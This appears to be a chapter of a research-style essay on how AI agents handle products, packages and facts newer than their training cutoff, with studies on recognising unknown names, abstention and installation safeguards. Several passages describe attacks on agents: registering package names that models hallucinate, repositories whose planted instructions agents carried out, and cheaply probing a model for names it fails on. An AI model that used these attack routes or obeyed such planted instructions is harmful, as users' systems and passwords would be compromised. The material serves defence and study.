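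Bayes' rule shows why it is hard to fix both kinds of error at once. A model that is 99% sure of an old fact will resist both false and true reports that it has changed. With L at 9, a correct report of a change would raise a 1% chance to only 8%. The agent needs a realistic estimate of how likely the fact is to have changed. For a fact with a half-life of 24 months and knowledge that is a year old, that chance is 29%, and the same report raises it to 79%. An agent that assumes too early a date will underestimate this chance and be too slow to accept correct news, even after it has searched.

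An attacker can exploit this error too. If a company announces that it has given up a web address, an agent that finds the announcement but sticks to its old belief may still visit the address, which someone else could own by then.

### Facts that change between the check and the action

Even a correct page can go out of date before the agent acts on it. Computer scientists call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) flaw, in which a program checks something and then acts as if it were still true after it has changed. For example, an agent might read a payment address in a shared document and send money to that address after someone has edited the document.

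Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how common this risk is in agents' work. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, has 66 simulated tasks in banking, travel booking, workplace chat and office work, each with at least two tool calls. They looked through each task's correct sequence of calls for a step that relied on information from an earlier one. In 56 of the 66 tasks, a change between the two steps could have made the agent act on outdated information.

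They tried three defences with an agent based on GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request to discourage risky plans reduced the number of vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. A monitor for risky pairs of tool calls detected 14% of the vulnerable plans. The third defence combined a check and the action that follows it into a single tool, which ran both without a model step in between. In the workplace chat tasks, this cut the average gap between check and action from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

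With all three tools together, the share of runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The 12% seems inconsistent with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66, so it probably counts only those the monitor detected. The monitor would have detected about 8 of the 55, which is 12% of 66. If so, most of the risky sequences remained, although the tools left an attacker much less time to exploit some of them.

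The problem also occurs within a single step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines browser agents when a web page changes after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research review, reports that the study found this weakness in ten open-source browser agents and on many real websites.

An attacker who has less than two seconds needs good timing or a page that changes automatically. Long unsupervised runs allow much more time. If days pass between looking up a package and installing it, a combined tool helps only if it repeats the lookup just before installing. In their first weeks, new things may also change more than old ones, as their makers move pages, rename packages and publish corrections. Earlier search results would then be least reliable for the subjects where the agent most depends on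 search.

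## Whether models can recognise what they do not know

An agent has to notice that its stored knowledge isn't good enough before it can search, ask its user or abstain. ChatGPT didn't notice this when it denied the raid on Caracas, and neither did the agents that typed a repository address from memory. Some gaps are much harder to notice than others, and some facts about a name are impossible to work out from memory.

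### Three questions about an unfamiliar name

When a user mentions Varnholt, the fictional database tool, an agent could usefully ask whether the model lacks the fact it needs, whether it lacks the fact because Varnholt is new, and whether Varnholt exists at all. The answers come in different combinations:

| Name | Does the model lack the fact? | Because it is new? | Does the thing exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
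| Varnholt, two weeks after its launch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A little-used package from 2017 | Probably | No | Yes |
| A tool that a scammer made up | Yes | No | No |
| A web address that changed owner last month | Yes, but it has an old answer | Yes | Yes |

An agent that doesn't notice a missing fact will guess. If it notices the gap but doesn't realise that the product is new, it may search a saved copy of the web that predates the product and conclude from the empty result that the user made a mistake. An agent that misjudges whether a product exists will either tell the user that a real product is imaginary or help to install a fake one. A changed web address is the hardest case to notice, because the model has an answer that used to be right.

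A model can't tell from its weights whether a new thing exists. Suppose two worlds are identical until 31 January 2026, when a model's training text ends. In one, a start-up launches a tool called Varnholt that September. In the other, a scammer makes up the name and the tool never exists. The training text is the same in both worlds, so the weights are too, and the same question about Varnholt will get the same answers, apart from random variation. Whether the model answers that Varnholt exists or that it doesn't, it will be wrong in one of the worlds.

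A larger model or a better training method would not help a model tell a real tool from a scammer's fake if both appeared after its training. The model can judge whether "Varnholt" sounds like a database tool, but a scammer can pick a name that does. To tell the two apart, the model needs information from outside its weights, such as a search result or the user's message.

### How little non-recognition proves

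A model's failure to recognise a name may be only weak evidence that the name is fake. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaving aside well-known names, 60% of the names an agent meets belong to new things, 25% to obscure older things and 15% to fakes. The model fails to recognise 95% of the new names, 80% of the obscure ones and 99% of the fakes. An unrecognised name then has about a 16% chance of being fake, barely above the 15% for all names in this group.

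| Type of name | Share of all names | Chance of going unrecognised | Unrecognised names as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 60% | 0.95 | 57.0% |
| Obscure | 25% | 0.80 | 20.0% |
| Fake | 15% | 0.99 | 14.85% |
| All | 100% | | 91.85% |

The chance that an unrecognised name is fake is 14.85 / 91.85, or about 16%, compared with 15% before the agent consulted its memory. The chance that the name is new also barely changes, rising from 60% to 62%. Real new names go unrecognised almost as often as fakes, so failing to recognise a name hardly helps the agent tell the two apart.

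An agent learns more when the model recognises a name. Real names that the model recognises make up 8% of all names, while fakes that it mistakenly recognises make up only 0.15%, so a recognised name has less than a 2% chance of being fake. But the model recognises fewer than one in twelve names.

Better memory would help only a little. A model that remembered everything from before its cutoff would recognise every obscure name, so only new names and fakes would go unrecognised. The chance that an unrecognised name was fake would then be 15 / 75, or 20%.

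A model's failure to recognise something is strong evidence that it is fake only if a real one should have been in the training text. Suppose an email describes a bank as a household name since 1990, and the model would fail to recognise 2% of real banks of that kind. With the same 15% starting chance that the bank is fake, not recognising it raises the probability to about 90%. A scammer can avoid this by saying that the bank opened last month.

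### What models know and what they say they know

Researchers can test whether models at least notice a missing fact. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called FinDendro from 2,226 dated facts about the American economy between 1999 and 2026. The facts are monthly figures such as inflation, month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. They wanted to know whether people who test a model's forecasts on past months can trust the model when it says it doesn't already know the outcome.

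Each model first had to pick the right value from three or four options. A separate question listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew it and once with a statement that it was guessing. The researchers measured accuracy only on the 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing on these would score about 27%.

| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it said it didn't |
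|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 38% | 31% |

GPT-5 claimed to know about half as much as it did, while Qwen3-8B, a small model, claimed to know about twice as much as it did. The comparison is rough, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts. Some of GPT-5's denials may also have been reasonable, since a person who was only fairly sure of an answer might also say "I don't know". GPT-5 said it didn't know Intel's closing share price for January 2021 but chose the correct $55.51 from a list, which is easier than recalling it.

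When an agent denies knowledge that it has, this usually leads only to an unnecessary search. An attacker hopes the agent will claim knowledge that it lacks, so facts from after a model's knowledge ends matter most. Qian and colleagues estimated where each model's knowledge ended from the quarter in which its accuracy dropped towards chance. GPT-5 disclaimed knowledge of all 231 later facts, GPT-4o of 97% of its later facts, DeepSeek-V3.2 of 96% and Llama 3.3 70B of 78%. Llama's accuracy fell to chance on figures from after mid-2021, but it still claimed to know figures from as late as early 2023. LLMLagBench found that the same model's knowledge of the news lasted until about September 2023, which suggests that effective cutoffs can differ by years between subjects.

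GPT-5's perfect record does not establish that it can recognise what it does not know, because every question named a month. A model can disclaim a figure for June 2025 simply because that date is later than its cutoff, without checking whether it can recall the figure. The researchers similarly conclude that models stop claiming knowledge at the date they take to be their limit. A request to clone a repository usually contains no date, so an agent can't use this shortcut.

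A model's answer of "I don't know" is also a poor sign that a fact is new. By the study's figures, GPT-5 gave this answer for about 510 facts from before its knowledge cutoff and 231 from after it. Only about three in ten of these answers were about facts too recent for it to know, although the proportion depends on the mix of facts in the test.

The wording of a prompt can change a model's reports about its knowledge, even if the knowledge stays the same. When asked to predict each financial figure, GPT-5 responded in 39% of cases that it already knew the outcome. When it was also told to assume that the date was the end of the month before, that share fell to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The tests covered only financial figures and models that are no longer the newest, and each model answered each question once.

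### Signals of familiarity inside the model

A model's activations may be a better guide than its answers to what it knows. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signals of familiarity in three small models, Llama 3.1 8B and two from Google's Gemma 2 family. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of separate signals, each active on only a few kinds of input.

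The researchers first asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a name known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. For each signal, they then calculated

score = share of known names that activate it − share of unknown names that activate it

A signal that was active on every known name and no unknown one would score 1. The researchers did the same in reverse to find signals of unfamiliarity. For both familiarity and unfamiliarity, they chose the signal with the highest minimum score across the four categories, so that it would work for more than one kind of name.

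These signals affect whether the model answers. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the unfamiliarity signal in the smallest model, it declined to answer almost every question. When they increased the familiarity signal, the model invented facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player it had previously said it didn't know.

They also tried the signals on 283 songs released after August 2024, which they took as the models' cutoff:

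| Model | Unfamiliarity signal active | Familiarity signal active |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53% | 6% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 13% |

For the smallest model, at least 41% of the new songs activated neither signal. Song titles are a hard test because many consist of ordinary words or repeat an older title, but product names have the same problem. A new tool called "Atlas" or "Beacon" shares its name with many older things. The researchers also acknowledge that some of the songs may have appeared in the training data.

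The unfamiliarity signal was also active on a misspelled name ("Michael Joordan"), an invented one ("Wilson Brown") and more than half of the new songs, which are real. It therefore indicates that the model has nothing to recall, but not whether the name is misspelled, invented or new.

The models made poor use of the signals when asked directly. The smallest model, for example, leaned towards "yes" when the question was "Are you sure you know the player X?" and it didn't know the name. Ferrando and colleagues also found that a signal in an earlier Gemma model was stronger before wrong answers than before right ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, the signal would be stronger before the wrong one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It may be useful as a warning, but it would miss many errors.

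### Names that are only half familiar

A 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude declines to answer by default. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, signals that lead to a reply such as "I can't find a record of that" are active at the start of any conversation, and a well-known name activates other signals that suppress them. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answered "Basketball". When the researchers replaced his name with Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, nothing suppressed the default and the model declined.

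This arrangement fails when the name is familiar to the model but the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous image-recognition paper by other people. His name had weakly activated the signals for a known person, which suppressed the default refusal, so the model produced a plausible title from his field. When the researchers reduced those signals enough, the model declined to answer. Their explanation is only partial, because many of their interventions had to be much stronger than the natural signals, and some didn't have the expected effect.

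New software often has a partly familiar name. A well-known company may release a tool the model has never seen, and the company's name could be enough to suppress a refusal. This may be one reason Claude Opus 4.5 so often gave Anthropic's GitHub account as the owner of recent projects. Names that closely resemble real ones, like many of the package names Churilov's models invented, might have the same effect. This is a guess, because nobody has checked whether such names activate the familiarity signals.

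The web address that changed owner is an extreme case because a familiarity signal would be fully active, wrongly indicating that the model can rely on its memory.

### How often current models guess

There is better data on how often newer models guess, but not on how they handle the knowledge cutoff. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, asks them difficult factual questions and counts how often they give a wrong answer when they could have declined. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software and other fields. The current version has 3,000, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

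Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines what it calls the hallucination rate as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted)

Questions that the model gets right don't count. In autumn 2026, the company's results for four leading models were:

| Model | Rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% |
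| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% means that when the model failed to give a correct answer, it gave a wrong one 59% of the time. It is not the share of all questions the model got wrong. The company also publishes a net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones. If that score is the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, then Gemini 4 Carbon, with a score of 54, answered about 59% of all questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Opus 5.5, with a score of 48, got more right, at about 65%, but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers, at about 17%.

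A model can have a low rate without knowing much. A model that declined every question would score 0%. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis results, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranked first with 1%. The rate also counts a confidently held false belief the same as a guess.

Developers can change this behaviour quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is 59%, but Artificial Analysis removed many easy questions from the test in October, so this figure may not be comparable with the earlier 51%.

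Models guess partly because of how developers and researchers grade them. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued that a test with no penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong one earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer loses a point, a guess that is right with probability p earns p − (1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half.

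These rates are little evidence of how models handle events after their cutoff, because Artificial Analysis doesn't report questions about recent events separately. A model might guess freely about an obscure legal rule and still decline nearly every question about last month's news. Claude Sonnet 4 declined nearly all the recent questions in LLMLagBench. The Artificial Analysis questions also have correct answers, so they don't test how a model responds to something that doesn't exist.

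### Training models to abstain

If guessing depends partly on incentives, developers could train models to abstain. Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried this in *When Silence Is Golden*, using questions about who held a position or had a particular relationship at a certain time. Some of the questions had no answer, such as one about who the actress Anna Karina's husband was in 1966 and 1967, but GPT-4o still named someone.

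The researchers compared training small models to imitate good answers with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different answers and a program rewards the better ones. A model with 1.5 billion weights, trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, gave exactly the right answer more often than GPT-4o, by 3.5 percentage points on the easier questions and 5.8 on the harder ones. It also correctly identified unanswerable questions 20% more often than a model that had only imitated answers. Imitation alone made models overconfident, and reinforcement learning carried a similar risk.

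The reward may explain part of that risk. A fully correct answer earned 2 points, a correct "No Answer" earned 1, and both a wrong answer and an unnecessary refusal earned nothing. (The model also earned half a point for using the right format.) Suppose the model estimates a 40% chance that its answer is right and a 50% chance that the question has no answer. Answering earns 0.8 points on average and abstaining only 0.5, so guessing earns more even though the guess is probably wrong. For an agent that installs software, the reward would need to subtract points for wrong answers.

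The method also doesn't carry over directly to new products. Zhou and colleagues gave the models a passage with most of the questions, and "unanswerable" meant that the passage gave no clear answer. A model can learn to spot a gap or contradiction in a passage, but an agent that installs Varnholt from memory has no passage to check.

In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer as of a given date and leave out anything later. For example, a model asked to describe Twitter as of May 2015 should not mention Elon Musk's purchase of the company or its renaming to X. Models often included such later facts. The instruction "Use only information available before" a date worked better than "Assume today is" that date, and both worked better before the question than after it. Qian and colleagues used the weaker "Assume today is" wording,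 so a stricter instruction might have affected GPT-5's accuracy more.

Ding and colleagues then had GPT-5.4 write critiques of answers, pointing out any fact that was too recent for the stated date, and trained two smaller models to produce such critiques. This reduced the leakage of later facts by 42 percentage points in one model and 38 in the other. But these models were learning to hold back facts they had, whereas an agent working after its cutoff lacks the facts and must avoid making them up. Learning to compare a fact's date with a stated date might help such an agent flag a product as possibly new, but the study didn't test this.

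### How false training text blurs real and invented names

Further training can also make a model worse at telling real names from invented ones. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) mainly aimed to make models believe false claims, such as that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, so that researchers could study how the models behave. One established method is to generate thousands of documents that treat the claim as true and train the model on them.

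To check for side effects, the researchers gave the models 24 real names and 24 invented ones of the same types. For example, they paired the invented mineral orrenite with the real mineral olivine, and the invented Ondari River with the Irrawaddy. They asked the models whether each name was real or fictional and measured the probability each model gave to "real". The separation score is the average probability for the real names minus the average for the invented ones, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the model can't tell them apart.

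| Version of Qwen3-8B | Separation | "Real" for real names | "Real" for invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.938 | 0.946 | 0.008 |
| Trained on one false fact (average of 25 models) | 0.620 | 0.963 | 0.343 |
| Trained on many false facts, each stated in its prompt | 0.842 | 0.958 | 0.116 |

After training on about 10,000 documents that supported a single false fact, the models accepted unrelated invented names much more readily. Their confidence in the real names didn't fall. Scores on three standard tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same, so a developer who relied on those tests would miss the damage. The models in the last row, which learned to accept a claim only when it appeared in a special part of the prompt, kept more of the distinction between real and invented names.

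All the real names in the test are long established, so the original model could do well by labelling every unfamiliar name as fictional. Its score of 0.938 therefore doesn't show that a model can tell a new real name from a fake. A real mineral that geologists named last month would probably have got the same answer as orrenite. Pairing invented names with real ones from after the cutoff would test this directly, and the separation should then be close to zero. The question also offered only "real" and "fictional" as answers, when the honest answer for an unfamiliar name is that the model can't tell.

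The study raises the concern that a model trained on documents about a company's new products might likewise learn to accept unfamiliar names more readily. Those documents are true, but the names in them are as unfamiliar to the model as invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger didn't test true documents, and they used small models, so this is only a possibility. A company could check for it by repeating their test before and after training.

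### Reliability when the attacker picks the cases

Suppose a developer reports that its agent notices gaps in its knowledge 99% of the time, averaged across new names. The risk of attack depends on how the misses are spread across names, which the average doesn't show. If the agent misses the gap in 1% of attempts for every name, an attacker who registers one of the agent's wrong guesses catches at most one request in a hundred. If it instead misses the gap every time for one name in a hundred and never for the rest, an attacker who finds that name can catch every request for it, provided that the agent always makes the same guess.

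An attacker can cheaply find a name that the model fails to recognise as unknown. At the prices for Claude Haiku 4.5, asking 20 short questions about each of 100 names would cost about $2. The name also has to be one that users will ask for, which limits the choice. But if 300 popular tools launch in a month and the model fails on 1% of their names, the attacker has three to exploit.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved more like the second agent when it cloned repositories, because whether it searched depended on the project. A claim that an agent is reliable should therefore be based on tests of the names it handles worst, using orders as well as questions. If an agent fails once in 1,000 attempts with a certain name, the chance of no failure in 3,000 attempts is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 attempts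 without a failure for each name and wording. The maker of an assistant would also have to repeat the test after each update, because updates can change how often the assistant searches.

An agent that passed a test of whether it recognises what it doesn't know would only have shown that it notices missing facts. It could still trust a fact that has changed, as models did when they named an earlier Winter Olympics host as the latest. An agent that notices a gap can also still be misled by the next page it reads. The security agents in *Poisoned Playbooks* adopted false claims about new flaws because they had nothing to check them against. No amount of testing could guarantee that a model can tell from memory whether a new product is real.

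## How an agent should act on something it does not recognise

A user asks an agent to install Varnholt, and the model can't tell from memory whether Varnholt is real. The agent can take the user's word, tell the user that Varnholt doesn't exist, look for outside evidence, or decline the task.

### Four ways to respond

Trusting the user is usually right. People rarely make up products when they ask for help, and in the invented figures from the last section, 84% of unrecognised names belonged to something real. But a user who says "install Varnholt" vouches only for the product. The agent still has to supply the package name or the owner's account, and most of the errors in the earlier experiments occurred at that step. The user may also be repeating what a scammer's email said.

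Denying that an unfamiliar thing exists would stop some scams. This makes sense when the thing, if real, should have appeared in the training text, like the bank that claimed to be a household name since 1990. But denial is usually wrong for anything that could be newer than the cutoff, and a user who has seen an agent deny real events will probably ignore its next warning about a fake.

An agent that suspends judgement on a claim searches for evidence and acts on what it finds. This takes time and exposes the agent to pages that an attacker may have written.

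Refusing to act is the only policy under which the agent never installs the wrong thing. It is reasonable when a mistake would do serious harm and the agent has no way to check. But the user still needs the tool, and may guess at how to install it or switch to a less careful agent.

When an agent does not recognise a product, its best default is to look for evidence that the product is real, because this is the only policy that lets it treat real and fake products differently. How much evidence it needs depends on what it is about to do.

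### What developers tell their models

Anthropic asks for something close to suspended judgement in the system prompts of its Claude apps. The 9 November instructions in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) give the model a cutoff of the end of May 2026 and state that Claude "neither confirms nor denies" claims about later events that it can't verify without a search. If a user asks about current office-holders, the model should give its latest information, say that it may be outdated, and point the user to web search.

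Anthropic also gave Claude Fable 5.1 a rule about web addresses, identifiers and names, which models tend to invent. If the model can't verify one, it should tell the user. If it has no real basis for one, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". An agent that followed this rule would never guess a repository's owner. The November prompt for Opus 5 doesn't include the rule.

Opus 5 has a stricter rule for children's over-the-counter medicines. The model should look up the product's label and compare it with an official copy. If it can't search or can't find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory". A similar rule could forbid coding agents from typing a package name from memory when the package might be newer than the cutoff.

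The same prompt describes one event from after the cutoff. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for almost three weeks to comply with American export controls. The prompt instructs the model to confirm the suspension if asked, and to check for newer information when it can. The model can trust this notice because it comes from the developer. The prompt also instructs the model to be cautious about text in a user's message that claims to come from Anthropic. But a developer can add only a few such notices, and nobody could write one for every new package.

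OpenAI's guidance concentrates on actions. The October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, which sets out how its models should behave, says agents should prefer reversible steps and, before using a tool, "evaluate the trustworthiness of both the tool itself and any specific endpoint". In one example, a user tells an agent to follow security instructions on a company wiki that an attacker has altered. The agent should notice the instruction to switch off two-factor authentication and ask the user before going further. A wrong package name is harder to catch because it doesn't look suspicious. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises.

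OpenAI and Anthropic differ slightly on when an agent should ask the user. OpenAI wants an agent to ask before a potentially damaging step if it is unclear where an instruction came from. The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7, in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, tells the model to try a tool that could answer the question before asking the user. For a new package, an agent can follow both by searching first and then asking about what it found.

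All of this describes how the companies want their models to behave. Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution*, its statement of Claude's intended character, that behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the published prompts are for chats with web search turned off and don't apply to the programming interface. A coding assistant that another company builds on Claude therefore has no such instructions unless that company writes them.

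### Confirming a name and its owner

An agent that finds an unfamiliar package in a registry also needs to know who owns it, because an attacker could have registered the name. It can start at the maker's official site, follow the link to the registry or repository, and use the exact name it finds there.

The link has to go from Varnholt's real site to the package, because only someone who controls the site can add it, while anyone who uploads a package can link to the site. This check stops nearly all wrong guesses about the package name or the account. It fails if the official page is out of date, as some companies' instruction files were, or if a thief has taken over the maker's account.

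The hard part is finding the official site of a company that isn't in the model's training data. A search may return a copycat, and a second unfamiliar page that supports the first may belong to the same attacker. The agent has to trace the site back to a source that an attacker couldn't have set up recently, such as an established newspaper or a contract that the user already holds. A new tool from Google is easier to confirm than one from a start-up, because the agent can start from a Google site that was in the training data.

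Asking another model is a poor way to check something an agent does not recognise. Raj and Sahu passed requests to a larger Llama model when a smaller one kept suggesting packages that their software flagged. The larger model produced code without flagged names in only 14 of 85 cases. Some of the flags were false, but two models trained on similar text are likely to lack the same information. If a tool was released after both models' training cutoffs, neither will know about it.

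### Fixed identifiers and approved lists

Names and version labels can point to different things over time, but a cryptographic hash stays tied to the exact contents of one file. It is a short code computed from those contents, and any change to the file produces a different code. If a project records the hash of a package that someone has checked, the installer can reject anything else that later appears under the same name. This protects against a change of owner, a replaced file and most changes between a check and an installation.

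A hash doesn't help an agent choose the right package. If the agent picks an attacker's package and records its hash, everyone on the project will install that package. The hash also keeps a flawed version in place until somebody updates it. An invented hash is at least harmless, because no file will match it and the installation will fail.

An approved list limits the agent to packages that someone at the company has reviewed. It blocks any unlisted name the agent invents, even if an attacker has already registered it. But almost any such list would have included "chalk" and "debug" when an attacker published malicious versions of them, so the list also needs to specify versions or hashes. A person has to review each new tool before it can be added. If reviews take weeks, programmers will look for ways around them.

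### What a minimum age blocks

A company can also refuse anything too new, based on either the age of the package, counted from its first publication, or the age of each release. The two rules protect against different attacks. A minimum age for releases would have blocked the malicious versions of "chalk", which were a few hours old, but a minimum age for packages would not have, because the package had existed for years.

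When a tool is new, a package's age is a poor guide to whether it is real or fake. In the Varnholt example, the start-up published "varnholt-db" on 7 September, the attacker registered "varnholt" on 8 September, and the agent installed the attacker's package on 21 September. A seven-day minimum age would have allowed both packages, and a 30-day minimum would have blocked both. Only a minimum of exactly 14 days would have allowed the real package and blocked the fake one that day. An attacker can also register a name and wait until the package is old enough to pass.

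Checking a web domain's age has a similar weakness. It exposes a phishing site registered yesterday, but someone who buys an old domain before its registration lapses may keep the original registration date, and the previous owner's history then makes the domain look trustworthy.

### Waiting periods and urgent patches

Waiting before accepting a new release gives others time to discover malware in it. If the release fixes a security flaw, waiting also leaves the flaw unpatched. The risk is greatest just after the fix appears, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw.

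Let a be the chance that a release contains malware, and d the chance that someone discovers the malware during the wait. Let f be the chance that the release fixes a flaw that affects the project, and e the chance that an attacker exploits the flaw during the wait. If both kinds of attack do equal damage, waiting reduces the expected loss when

a × d > f × e

Suppose, with invented figures, that one release in 100,000 contains malware and that 90% of that malware is discovered within a week. Waiting a week then prevents 9 compromises per million releases. If 2% of releases fix a relevant flaw, and attackers exploit one in 10,000 of those flaws within the week, waiting also causes 2 compromises per million, so the company should wait.

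Suppose a release is known to fix a flaw in the project, and attackers have a 1% chance of exploiting that flaw within the week. Waiting would cause 10,000 compromises per million such releases and prevent only 9. Using the same waiting period for every release is therefore a bad policy, even if that period is right for most of them.

The incidents described earlier suggest that even a short wait can help against malware. A one-day wait would have avoided the malicious npm releases of September 2025. It would also have delayed the outside systems that downloaded Claude's malicious package within about an hour during a security test. These are only two cases, and any such list omits malware that nobody noticed.

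Routinely waiting an extra week would also make little difference for agents, since the models in PinTrace often chose versions that were already years old. When agents chose a flawed version in the pull requests that Singla and colleagues examined, a fixed one was usually already available, and a waiting period doesn't affect that kind of mistake.

A sensible policy is to wait before installing new releases, except for urgent fixes. But an attacker who knows about the exception will describe a malicious release as an urgent fix. Whoever controls the package writes the release notes, so they can't justify skipping the wait. The agent should look for a report of the flaw from someone outside the package's project, such as a vulnerability database entry that names the fixed version. It should also check whether the project it is working on uses the vulnerable code and whether strangers can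 reach that code. If so, a person can approve the update immediately or switch off the affected feature until the wait is over.

Even if everyone waits before installing a new package, malware in it can still be discovered without any victims, because security companies scan new packages automatically. Malware that stays inactive for longer than the waiting period is harder to deal with, and a longer wait helps only until attackers extend the inactive period to match.

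### Asking the user and limiting the damage

An agent can ask the user for information that no search would find, such as which of two tools with the same name a colleague recommended. This works badly when the user doesn't know the answer. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), which reports the HalluSquatting experiments, points out that people remember a project's name and not its owner. If an agent asks whether "varnholt/varnholt" is correct, the user may well say yes because it looks right.

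Questions also become less effective when an agent asks them too often. OpenAI warns that asking for trivial confirmations could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests". In an earlier calculation, about one package name in 1,900 was invented and still passed an existence check. At that rate, an agent that asked about 50 packages every working day would take about 38 working days to reach the first bad one, and the user would have approved almost 1,900 harmless ones by then. A question is more useful if it is rare and includes what the agent found, such as when the package first appeared and who published it.

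Limiting an agent's permissions helps when every other check has failed. If an agent installs a package in an isolated environment with no passwords and little network access, a malicious script in the package cannot steal any. In eight tests of six coding assistants, Spira and colleagues found that the agents fetched the wrong repository in 89 of 160 attempts and carried out its planted instructions in 55. Stricter permissions could have stopped many of those 55, even after the agents had fetched the wrong repository.

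OpenAI proposes that an agent and its user agree on a scope, a written limit on the tools, money and time the agent may use. Every scope has an end time and also applies to subagents. A scope reduces the damage from a bad package, but it usually allows the agent to install packages, so it doesn't stop the agent from choosing the wrong one. Isolation also can't protect a company's customers if a malicious package becomes part of the finished product.

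### Installing a tool two months newer than the model

Suppose an agent's model has a cutoff of 30 June 2026, and a start-up launches Pellworth, a tool for reading server logs, on 31 August. On 21 September, a programmer tells the agent to add Pellworth to a project. The programmer's company lets its agents install releases at least seven days old, but requires approval for packages less than 30 days old.

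The date and cutoff that the surrounding software gave the agent show that it could have missed almost three months of launches. The model does not recognise "Pellworth", but that is no reason to doubt the programmer. The obvious package name is "pellworth", but this is only a guess, so the agent searches.

The agent finds a site presented as the start-up's, a second site with a similar design, and an article in a trade magazine founded long before the cutoff. The article links to the first site, whose installation page gives the package name as "pellworth-cli". The agent looks up "pellworth-cli" and "pellworth" on the registry. The start-up's account published "pellworth-cli" on 31 August. A different account published "pellworth" a day later and linked it to the start-up's real site, but that link doesn't show that the start-up published the package.

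The newest release of "pellworth-cli" is two days old. The previous release is 12 days old and no vulnerability database lists a flaw in it, so the agent chooses that one. Because the package is only three weeks old, the agent asks the programmer for approval. Its message gives the package's name, publisher and age, cites the magazine article, and warns that another account owns the more obvious name.

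After the programmer agrees, the agent installs the package in an isolated environment that holds no passwords and can connect only to the registry. It runs the project's tests there and records the package's hash, so that later installations get the same file. The process might take a few minutes, and the agent asks the programmer one question.

If the agent had found no magazine article, its only evidence that the package was legitimate would have been the start-up's own site, and it should have told the programmer so. If the start-up were a scam that had built a convincing site and fooled the journalist, the package would have passed every check, and only the isolated environment would have kept the scammer from getting the programmer's passwords.

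### A reported change in the law

Suppose a user tells an agent that the government has cut the deadline for filing company accounts from nine months to six, starting on 1 October 2026. The agent's model learned the nine-month deadline in training and has a cutoff in June. Its training is good evidence of the old rule but almost no evidence of whether the rule has changed since the cutoff.

Laws are easier to check than packages because governments publish them in an official record, where a stranger can't add an entry for a few dollars. An attacker would have to imitate the government's site or lead the agent to a misleading article. But laws are also harder to check because an accurate report may not apply to the case at hand. A headline about a shorter deadline may describe a bill that parliament hasn't passed, or a law that covers only accounting years that begin after October. The agent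 has to find out when the law takes effect and whom it covers.

Sometimes the agent can act safely without knowing which rule is in force. If it files the accounts within six months, for example, it meets both deadlines. But a tax payment has to use one rate or the other, so without a reliable source the agent should prepare both versions and leave the payment to a person.

Office-holders are a similar case. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, notes that Anthropic's prompt for Claude 4.6 had to state that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on 20 January 2025. According to Willison, the model denied that Trump was president because of its cutoff combined with its knowledge that he had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. Anthropic dropped the statement from the prompt for Claude 4.7, whose cutoff was January 2026.

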